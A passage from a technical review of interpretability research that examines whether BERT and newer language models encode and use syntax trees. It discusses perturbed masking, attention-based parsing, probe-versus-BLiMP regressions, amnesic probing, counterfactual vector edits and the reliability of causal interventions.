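| Parser's trees | 76.08 | 72.02 | 80.98 | 72.28 |
| BERT's trees | 75.99 | 72.01 | 81.21 | 73.00 |

Wu and colleagues correctly conclude that BERT's trees are as useful as the parser's or slightly better, but everything except the plain LSTM is almost as useful. On restaurant reviews, accuracy is 0.09 points higher with BERT's trees than with plain position, or about one case in a test set of 1,120. On laptop reviews it is 0.76 points higher, or about five cases in 638. Differences of this size are weak evidence about the trees, because the chain and the position version differ by 0.84 points on laptops even though they use nearly the same information, since distance along a chain is just distance in words.

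The parser's trees don't do much better than the baselines either, and on restaurant reviews the chain has a higher macro-F1 than the parser. This may be because word distance already favours the right word, as in the example, where "great" is two words from "salads" and "hated" is five. If correct trees barely help with a task, matching their score on it is weak evidence that induced trees capture syntax.

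In *Does syntax matter?*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with two more networks, ASGCN and RGAT. ASGCN passes information along the edges of the tree. RGAT attaches every word directly to the thing under review and labels the link with a grammatical relation or a tree distance. They used perturbed masking on BERT and RoBERTa, and on copies of both that they had first fine-tuned (trained further) on the sentiment task. These are the accuracies on laptop reviews for two of the networks.

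| Trees | ASGCN (%) | PWCN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 73.98 | 73.35 |
| BERT | 74.29 | 73.82 |
| RoBERTa | 74.76 | 73.98 |
| Parser | 75.54 | 75.86 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 74.85 | 74.96 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 76.33 | 76.95 |

Without fine-tuning, the induced trees are close to the chain and usually worse than the parser's. Dai and colleagues say their PWCN results agree with those of Wu and colleagues, which is true for restaurant reviews, but on laptop reviews BERT's trees score 2 points below the parser's. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues used Chu-Liu/Edmonds, while Wu and colleagues used the Eisner algorithm with a preference for short links. Dai and colleagues found the clearest disagreement with the earlier result when using RGAT, but that comparison puts induced trees at a disadvantage because they lack the relation labels that RGAT uses.

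The trees from fine-tuned RoBERTa scored about 1.1 points higher on average than the parser's. Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes the trees link the thing being reviewed more directly to the adjectives that express an opinion about it. In their example "great food but the service was dreadful", the useful link is between "service" and "dreadful". Training on sentiment made the trees better for sentiment, but that is no reason to think it gave RoBERTa a better grammar of English. A tree's usefulness for this task is therefore poor evidence that the tree is syntactic.

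They also found that RoBERTa with a small classifier on top did about as well as the best earlier systems, and that adding trees did not clearly improve it. Millière describes the trees of Wu and colleagues as highly accurate, but a UAS of 41.7% is not high. Millière also says the trees improved performance on tasks such as sentiment analysis, but word positions alone give most of that improvement.

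### Where BERT's trees depart from the annotation

In *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl (2024) took the natural-syntax claim seriously and examined what such a syntax would be like. He repeated the best version of perturbed masking on PUD, leaving out seven sentences with mismatched word numbers, and compared each word's head with the annotated one. The heads differed for 58% of the 21,047 words, which is equivalent to the UAS of 41.7%. He adds a breakdown of these differences.

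The most common difference, accounting for 35% of the total, is that BERT's tree attaches a word to the root of the sentence, usually the main verb, when the annotation attaches it to another word. In "projects include extending the district", the annotation makes "district" the object of "extending", but BERT's tree attaches it to "include". The table gives the share of subjects and objects whose head differs from the annotation.

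| Word | Annotated head is the root (%) | Annotated head is in an embedded or attached clause (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 24 | 64–92 |
| Subject of a passive verb | 29 | 91–94 |
| Object | 15 | 66–78 |

Buder-Gröndahl infers that BERT's trees lack recursion, the nesting of one clause, with its own subject and object, inside another. He doesn't think a different annotation scheme would fix this, because no serious theory of grammar assigns the object of an embedded clause to the main verb.

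The preference for the root partly explains the contrast in the table. A procedure that attached every word to the root would have 0% in the left column and 100% in the right, without any information about subjects or objects. But the preference doesn't explain all the differences. Of the 101 subjects of complement clauses that changed heads, 66 went to the root, while only 36 of the 86 objects in adverbial clauses did.

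A rough calculation from the counts in his appendix gives the root about 5.4 dependents per sentence in the annotation and about 8.0 in BERT's trees. Chance is unlikely to explain this preference for the root, which would have only about two dependents in a random tree. BERT's trees are right for about 69% of the words that the annotation attaches to the root, but for only 28% of those it attaches elsewhere. Attaching every word to the root would give a UAS of about 30%, because Wu and colleagues supply the correct root. The score of 41.7% therefore depends heavily on the root, the one word that the annotation supplies.

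Many of the other differences make no grammatical sense either. In "this will put new limits on", BERT's tree attaches "new" to "put" instead of "limits". In "there was a time", it attaches both "a" and "time" to "was". Even linguists who treat the determiner as the head of a noun phrase would attach "time" to "a".

Prepositions are the main exception. In "browse at the morning market", BERT's tree attaches "at" to "browse" and "market" to "at", as the SUD scheme would. The pattern becomes unreliable when the phrase modifies anything other than the root. The attachments for possessives sometimes make sense too. In "Clinton's large bank account", for example, "'s" is the head of "Clinton".

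Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the relations they recovered were simple and local. Buder-Gröndahl disputes that closeness explains the differences between BERT's trees and the annotation, because words are on average about as far from their heads in BERT's trees (3.66 words) as in the annotation (3.52). But similar averages don't rule out that explanation, because BERT's trees could contain both too many links between neighbours and too many long links to the root. For example, nine links between neighbours and one link of 28 words average 3.7.

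He tentatively suggests that the root is influential because the main verb helps to predict many other words. It affects their grammatical form and limits what they are likely to mean, so a model trained to fill gaps would learn to rely on it.

He acknowledges that the study is limited to one model, one method and one English dataset. BERT's trees have no relation labels, so he had to take them from the annotation to sort the differences into types. He found his examples by reading individual trees, which covered only a small part of the data.

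### A strange grammar or a poor measure

Buder-Gröndahl concludes that human grammar may be the wrong analogy for BERT, and that researchers should explain language models in the models' own terms. But his results could also mean that BERT's vectors encode ordinary grammar and that impact is a poor measure of it.

His explanation of the root's influence supports the rival account at least as well. If the main verb helps to predict many words, hiding it will move many vectors, whatever grammar those vectors encode. A person filling the gap in "projects include extending the ___" would find "projects include" helpful because it suggests a list of planned works, but would still know that the missing word is the object of "extending". Impact measures how much one word helps to predict another, and the word that helps most need not be the head.

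Hoover and colleagues' LSTM results also support the rival explanation, since training the network to reconstruct parse trees hardly changed the score of its impact trees.

*Syntactic Substitutability* makes a more direct comparison by testing whether induced trees link a subject to its verb across a relative clause, as in "The pilot that the minister likes cooks" (an object relative) or "The customer that hates the skater swims" (a subject relative). A link from the verb to either the subject's noun or its determiner counts as correct. The substitutions in the second row are explained below.

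| Source of the numbers | Object relatives (%) | Subject relatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's attention weights | 71.1 | 54.7 |
| Attention weights averaged over substitutions | 79.5 | 63.0 |
| Zhang and Hashimoto's statistical dependence | 8.9 | 1.9 |

On ordinary short sentences, Zhang and Hashimoto's method does slightly better than the attention method. Here it misses nearly every link, although BERT's attention weights contain information about many of them. A measure of how strongly words predict each other can therefore miss structure that another parameter-free method finds.

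The test doesn't include perturbed masking, which might do well on it for the wrong reason, since the verb in question is the root of the sentence and BERT's trees attach too many words to the root. A fairer test would also check the link between "minister" and "likes".

The phrase trees raise a different problem. Niu and colleagues found that they resemble right-branching trees more than annotated ones. Buder-Gröndahl argues that critics of the method's scores overlook its goal, which is to find BERT's own syntax even where it differs from linguistic theory. This answers the complaint about low agreement with the treebank, but not the comparison with right-branching trees, which can be built without a treebank or a model. If BERT's own syntax is mostly right-branching, the claim to have found it is much less interesting than it sounds.

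Niu and colleagues propose returning to fitted probes and comparing their results with and without BERT's vectors. They trained one network to write out a sentence's phrase structure from BERT's vectors, part-of-speech tags and Roark-Hollingshead distances, and another to do so from the tags and distances alone. The output was a well-formed tree for 18.1% of sentences with BERT and 16.5% without. It was exactly right, including labels, for 4.7% with BERT and 5.3% without. They conclude that BERT holds important syntactic information but not enough to reproduce syntax entirely. These results only weakly support either half of that conclusion. The distances alone determine the shape of the tree, so a probe that rarely produces a well-formed tree even with them is too unreliable to reveal much about BERT.

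BERT's grammar may still be unusual, but the odd trees are not yet evidence of that. The case would be stronger if methods that don't use impact also attached too many words to the main verb when applied to BERT.

### Other methods without fitted parameters

Attention weights are the most common alternative. For each word, an attention head in a Transformer computes weights that control how much information the word's next vector receives from each word in the sentence. A spanning-tree algorithm can use these weights in place of impacts. Some of BERT-base's 144 heads closely follow particular relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, but earlier work found none that parses whole sentences.

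Someone therefore has to choose the attention heads, and this choice uses annotation. In 2020, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Rosa chose heads for each grammatical relation by comparing them with 1,000 annotated sentences. Their trees have a UAS of 52.8% on PUD, 11 points higher than perturbed masking. They fitted no weights, but choosing one head out of 144 can use about 7 bits of information from the treebank, and they made such choices for many relations.

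*Syntactic Substitutability* tries to depend less on annotation by using a general property of grammar. If two words stand in a grammatical relation, other words of the same category should be able to replace either of them without changing the structure. "The kids run in a park" has the same tree as "the girls run in a park" and "the kids play in a park". The method works as follows:

1. Mask each word in turn and let BERT suggest replacements.
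2. Keep the replacements that have the same part of speech.
3. Average the attention weights over the resulting sentences.
4. Build the maximum spanning tree.

Averaging should cancel out weights that come from the meanings of particular words. It raises UUAS on PUD from 44.3% to 46.4%, and the score increases steadily with the number of substitutions. The higher score is still only about 4 points above the chain, which Hoover and colleagues put at 42% on the same treebank.

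The method relies on linguistic assumptions in several places. The researchers used a part-of-speech tagger trained on annotated text to decide which replacements were acceptable, and a section of the Penn Treebank to choose the layer. They also assumed that words of the same category are interchangeable, which is a claim about grammar, although most theories share it.

The same trees score 59.0% against SUD annotation and 46.4% against UD. UD's link between a verb and the noun in a prepositional phrase is almost never in the trees (2.3%), while the corresponding SUD link usually is (79.3%). Kulmizev and colleagues found a preference for UD when they used a fitted probe on multilingual BERT. The two studies differ in model as well as method, but the conflict is a reason not to treat either preference as a fact about BERT. The preference for SUD agrees with Buder-Gröndahl's finding on prepositions.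 It may also reflect word order, since English prepositions often come right after the word they modify. Scoring a chain against SUD would show how much of the 59.0% could be reached without a model.

Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, measures how similar each pair of items is in the model's vectors and in a reference, then checks whether the two sets of similarities agree. It fits no parameters and builds no trees. Suppose the items are "The chef made soup", "The girl read books" and "Who left?" The first two have the same tree, so they are the closest pair in a reference based on trees. If they are also the closest pair in the model's vectors, the vectors and the reference agree on that point.

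Millière describes a 2019 study by Chrupała and Alishahi that used annotated trees as the reference and found a significant correspondence with several language models. The method has no fitted weights, so the annotation can't leak into them. But it can only find structure that the researcher puts into the reference, so it can't discover syntax unique to the model.

Tree projection comes closer to testing for such a syntax because, unlike a spanning-tree algorithm, it can show that the model isn't tree-like. Millière reports that Murty and colleagues found that Transformers became more tree-like as they trained on datasets that test whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways, and that the more tree-like models generalized better. The method's main assumption is the choice of tree-structured models for the comparison.

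The method in *Perturbation* differs from perturbed masking, despite the similar name, because it fine-tunes the model on one altered example and so changes the model's weights, not just its input. For instance, the researchers train a model to prefer the made-up word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". If "glam" then becomes more likely in other sentences about the bird but not in sentences about ducking one's head, the model treats the two senses differently.

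For syntax, they studied constructions in which a word such as "who" belongs to an empty position later in the sentence, as in "I know who the man liked". They altered one such sentence in Pythia-1.4B, a left-to-right model. The change carried over to other constructions with an empty position far more than to nearly identical sentences without one, such as "I know that the man liked him". The untrained model didn't show this difference, which emerged during training. In a separate experiment on word endings, changes did spread in an untrained network, but only between words that shared a piece.

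The result is evidence that these constructions share something in the model, and it doesn't depend on a treebank or on any assumption about distances between vectors. The researchers' linguistic assumptions still affect which example they alter, which sentences they compare and which differences they control for. They can test whether two constructions share something in the model only if they think to compare them, and the method doesn't produce a tree for an arbitrary sentence.

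## Extractable or used: behaviour and intervention

The structural probe only reads vectors, so a model can score high on it and still ignore the tree, as in the imagined case of the engineer who appended a parser's output to every vector. Perturbed masking does intervene, but on the input. If "are" is hidden in "The keys to the cabinet are big", and hiding "keys" as well makes "are" less likely, the model was using "keys" to predict the verb. But a model that parses the sentence and a model that makes every verb agree with the first noun would both show this drop, and the method could link "keys" to "are" in both. An induced tree therefore shows which words affect which predictions, but not whether the effect passes through a tree inside the model.

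The structural probe's matrix *B* picks out a part of each vector that a researcher can alter without changing the words, which makes the probe useful for testing whether models rely on the trees it finds. A less direct test, which requires no alteration, is to check whether models with better trees are also better at grammar, as they might be if they rely on those trees.

### Probe scores and grammatical judgements

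Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison on 32 models with public weights and 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, seven use context on both sides, and four are versions of T5, which has one network to process the input text and another to generate the output.

They fitted three syntax probes to each model: the structural probe with 256 rows, the orthogonal probe, and the head-word probe. For all three, they used Penn Treebank sentences that an automatic parser had labelled with Universal Dependencies trees. The head-word probe also measures distances after a linear map, but it is trained only to place each word closer to its head than to other words, and it is scored by UAS. As a control, they fitted the probe that predicts distances between static GloVe vectors, a task that requires no syntax.

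The grammatical tests came from BLiMP, a 2020 collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 13 phenomena. One pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. (Models that don't read from left to right have no simple sentence probability, so the researchers used a substitute that adds up each word's log probability given all the others.)

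They then fitted a linear regression across the 32 models to predict BLiMP accuracy from each model's average probe score on the grammatical sentences.

| Predictor | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| GloVe control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
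| GloVe control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that 10 extra points of UUAS go with 1.3 more points of accuracy. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, with a correction that can push it below zero. None of the syntax probes predicts accuracy significantly. The only significant predictor is the GloVe control on the head-word probe's layers, which explains 12% of the variation.

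The researchers also ran the regressions for each phenomenon and corrected the p-values for the 13 tests. Structural-probe scores did not predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement (slope −0.11) or on sentences like "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", where "who" is the object of a later verb (slope −0.03). They did predict accuracy on anaphor agreement, the choice between words like "himself" and "themselves" (slope 0.17, p = 0.019). The orthogonal probe gave the same result, with p = 0.002.

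Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this exception is spurious, because the GloVe control predicts accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (p = 0.009). This shows that a probe without syntax can predict accuracy on a grammatical test, but the control does not predict accuracy on anaphor agreement itself, and adding it to the regression hardly changes the structural probe's slope. Their better reason is that the models' accuracies on anaphor agreement lie between about 93% and 100%, so the fitted line depends on very small differences.

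The researchers also looked only at the link that decides which sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this link joins "prints" and "aggravate". They used two sets of pairs for subject–verb agreement and two for sentences like the one about Marcus, choosing the sets on which earlier models had done worst. For each sentence, they checked whether the structural probe found the link and whether the model preferred the grammatical version. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only about 40% to 60% of sentences for most models.

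This match rate also needs a baseline. If a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model judges 70% of pairs correctly, the two outcomes would match 54% of the time even if they were unrelated (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The observed match rates are roughly what one would expect if the probe's success were unrelated to the model's.

They also compared, within each model, the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model judged correctly with that of sentences from pairs it misjudged. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly higher UUAS on the correctly judged pairs for at least five models. But this test has little power when a model rarely fails, because at 98% accuracy only 20 of the 1,000 sentences come from misjudged pairs.

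### Why the relation is weak

One explanation is that the models may differ too little for a correlation to show. Their overall BLiMP accuracy ranges from about 78% to 87%, and a regression on 32 points can miss a modest effect. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's slope, so a UUAS 10 points higher could go with accuracy as much as 3 points higher. The mix of models also adds noise, because the probe puts left-to-right models at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they judge sentences. But small differences between models can't explain the mismatches within a model, and accuracy varies widely on the hard sets.

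Another possible explanation is that the tests depend on only part of a tree. "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" has six links, and the one between "guests" and "donate" determines the verb form. A probe that misses only that link gets a UUAS of 83%, while a probe that finds only that link gets 17%. This could easily weaken the overall regression, but it doesn't explain the results for the critical links, which were based only on the relevant part of the tree.

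The probe may also miss the structure that the model uses. This seems the most likely explanation for the hard agreement sets, which put a distracting noun between subject and verb, because Diego-Simón and colleagues found that one such noun is often enough to mislead the probe. Alternatively, the model may judge these pairs without a tree, for instance by carrying the subject's number forward until it reaches a verb.

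Agarwal and colleagues' negative finding is good evidence against ranking models' grammar by probe scores. It does not show whether models use what probes find, although they write that it "preempts" that question. Even if all 32 models relied on trees, they might encode them about equally well, and the remaining differences in UUAS would then be mostly noise and would predict nothing.

### Removing a property

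In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that the directions the classifier uses become zero.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.
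4. Pass the vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how often it still picks the right word.

Suppose subjects have the vector (2, 1, 5) and objects have (−2, −1, 5), and the first classifier uses only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, 1, 5) and (0, −1, 5), which a second classifier can still tell apart. Setting the second number to zero as well makes both vectors (0, 0, 5), so no classifier can tell them apart.

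Any damage to a vector might hurt prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They ran the experiment with the word to be predicted visible in the input and again with it hidden.

| Property | Word in input | Directions removed | Accuracy before (%) | After random removal (%) | After removing property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to head | visible | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
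| Relation to head | hidden | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | visible | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | hidden | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Start of a phrase | visible | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Start of a phrase | hidden | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that both parts of speech and dependency relations are important for word prediction. The evidence is good for parts of speech, since removing them lowers accuracy far more than removing random directions does. The evidence for dependency relations is weak. A vector in this version of BERT has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions lowers accuracy nearly as much. When the word is hidden, the count of removed directions exceeds 768, because each round adds 41 to the count whether or not those directions are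 new. Removing dependency relations and removing random directions then give identical accuracy.

A second control supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but for dependency relations it reached only 73.8% with the word visible and 20.5% with it hidden. The procedure had therefore removed much more than the dependency labels.

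The start of a phrase, for example, is extractable but apparently not used at that point in the network. A linear probe finds it with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing it makes almost no difference. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The removal is also incomplete, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find. When the researchers removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. None of these properties is a tree, either. A word's relation label doesn't identify its head, so even a perfect result for labels would not show that BERT uses tree distances. Deleting the part of the vector that *B* picks out would test that more directly, and if *B* has 64 rows, it would remove only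 64 directions.

### Shifting vectors toward another parse

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed the tree instead of deleting it. They used sentences with two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [hidden] falling". The hidden word should be "were" if the boy and the dog belong together, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

They ran BERT-large up to a chosen layer and adjusted the vectors at that layer by gradient descent until a probe's output came as close as possible to one of the two parses. The probe's weights stayed fixed. BERT's remaining layers then processed the edited vectors and predicted the hidden word.

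Suppose a distance probe puts two words at 0 and 2 along one direction, a squared distance of 4, but the new parse links them directly, so the squared distance should be 1. Gradient descent moves them to 0.5 and 1.5. With a linear probe and plain gradient descent, only the part of each vector that *B* picks out would change. Tucker and colleagues' edits were less confined to that part, because their optimizer rescales the step for each number separately and their best results came from a non-linear distance probe with three layers.

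At layers 4 to 21 of 24, on 243 sentences like the one about the dog, editing toward the plural parse made plural verbs more likely than editing toward the singular parse did. The other test used 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet [hidden] ran". An adverb such as "immediately" fits if the vet ran, and a word such as "she" fits if the dog scratched the vet. Editing toward the parse in which the vet ran favoured adverbs at layers 5 to 19. The linear distance probe had weaker effects, and the depth probe had no consistent effect.

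This is better evidence of use than any probe score, because the predictions moved in the direction grammar requires while the words stayed the same. Tucker and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that their edits resemble adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Both parses are valid, so the edits steer BERT between two correct readings.

The edits could work even if BERT doesn't use a tree. They also change the vector at the masked position, which may encode what kind of word belongs there. If the probe's distances partly depend on that information, an edit that moves them toward the adverb parse could simply make the vector more like one for an adverb.

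A failure to find an effect is also hard to interpret. The same method had no consistent effect on a BERT model trained further to answer questions, and the researchers suggested that this model may not use the syntax that the probe detects. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) offered another explanation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* If a vector holds two copies of the tree, the probe may read one while the model uses the other, so an edit guided by the probe would change the copy that the model doesn't use.

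They found signs of such duplication. In ordinary BERT, the first half of each vector held an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth, the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) They then trained probes with random parts of the input switched off, which forces a probe to use every copy. Edits made with these dropout probes changed the question-answering model's answers in the expected direction, and this now worked with depth probes too.

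Dropout made the probes worse at recovering trees, so the probe that extracts a tree most accurately isn't necessarily the best guide to what the model uses. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the edits never shifted more than 1% of the probability, even with dropout.

### The damage an edit can do

The main objection to both kinds of intervention is that an edit may damage other information or create vectors that no real sentence would produce. The model's predictions would then change for reasons unrelated to the property. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a more powerful edit may transform the property more completely, but it may also do more collateral damage.

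Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both effects on subject–verb agreement in BERT. In "The boy with the keys [hidden] the door", they edited the encoding of the subject's number and, as far as each method allowed, left the encoding of the number of "keys" unchanged. They then checked the result with separately trained probes. Completeness measures how fully the subject's number changed, and selectivity (defined differently from Hewitt and Liang's) measures how well the other noun's number was preserved. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean.

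| Method, final layer | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, switches the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient-based, switches the number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear, removes the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

INLP, the removal method used in *Amnesic Probing*, did badly on completeness. Canby and colleagues think removal itself is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but no English sentence has a noun without number, so a vector with number removed corresponds to no input. The probes that check the edit were not trained on such vectors, so their predictions are uncertain.

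Gradient-based edits, which include Tucker and colleagues' method, did a lot of collateral damage in the final layer but were the most reliable methods in the first nine of BERT's 12 layers. This is mildly reassuring about the 2021 results, which came mostly from middle layers. But switching one noun between singular and plural is a much smaller change than adjusting the representation of every word in a sentence to fit a new tree, and nobody has measured the damage from the larger edit in this way.

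The most reliable edit, AlterRep, also had the largest effect on behaviour, making BERT predict the wrong verb form almost every time. This is weaker evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than it seems, because the edit was to the final vector at the hidden position, just before BERT predicts a word. At that point, the subject's number is hardly distinguishable from the number of the verb BERT is about to predict. An edit at an earlier layer, or at the subject's position, would reveal more about how BERT gets from the subject's number to the verb's.

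### Newer models

Recent interventions mostly target a choice between constructions. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) examines how Gemma-2 uses phrases beginning with "with". These can describe a noun or modify a verb, and "with the telescope" in "saw the boy with the telescope" can do either. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) studies structural priming, the tendency to reuse a construction from a recent sentence. For instance, someone who has just read "The chef gave the waiter a plate" is more likely to write "showed the guest a table" than "showed a table to the guest".

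The researchers extracted a vector from the first sentence and found that adding it to a model's internal vectors produces priming. They then edited the part of it that encodes verb bias, how strongly a verb favours one construction over another. The model's later preferences shifted as predicted, so it uses this encoding. But a preference for a construction is a much simpler thing than a tree over the words of a sentence. (The activation patch in the minimalist-phase study measures changes in the probe's distances and not in the model's output, so it can't show use.)

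*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives another reason for caution about using probes to guide edits, although it isn't about syntax. It reports that probes for various concepts learn directions that predict the concept well but have little effect on the model's output. Steering means adding a probe's direction to the model's vectors to push the output toward a concept. Restricting each probe to directions with a large effect improved steering by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, and the probes still detected the concepts about as well. If the same is true of syntax trees, some of the directions in *B* will predict tree distance but have little influence on the next word, and edits along them could fail even in a model that relies on trees.
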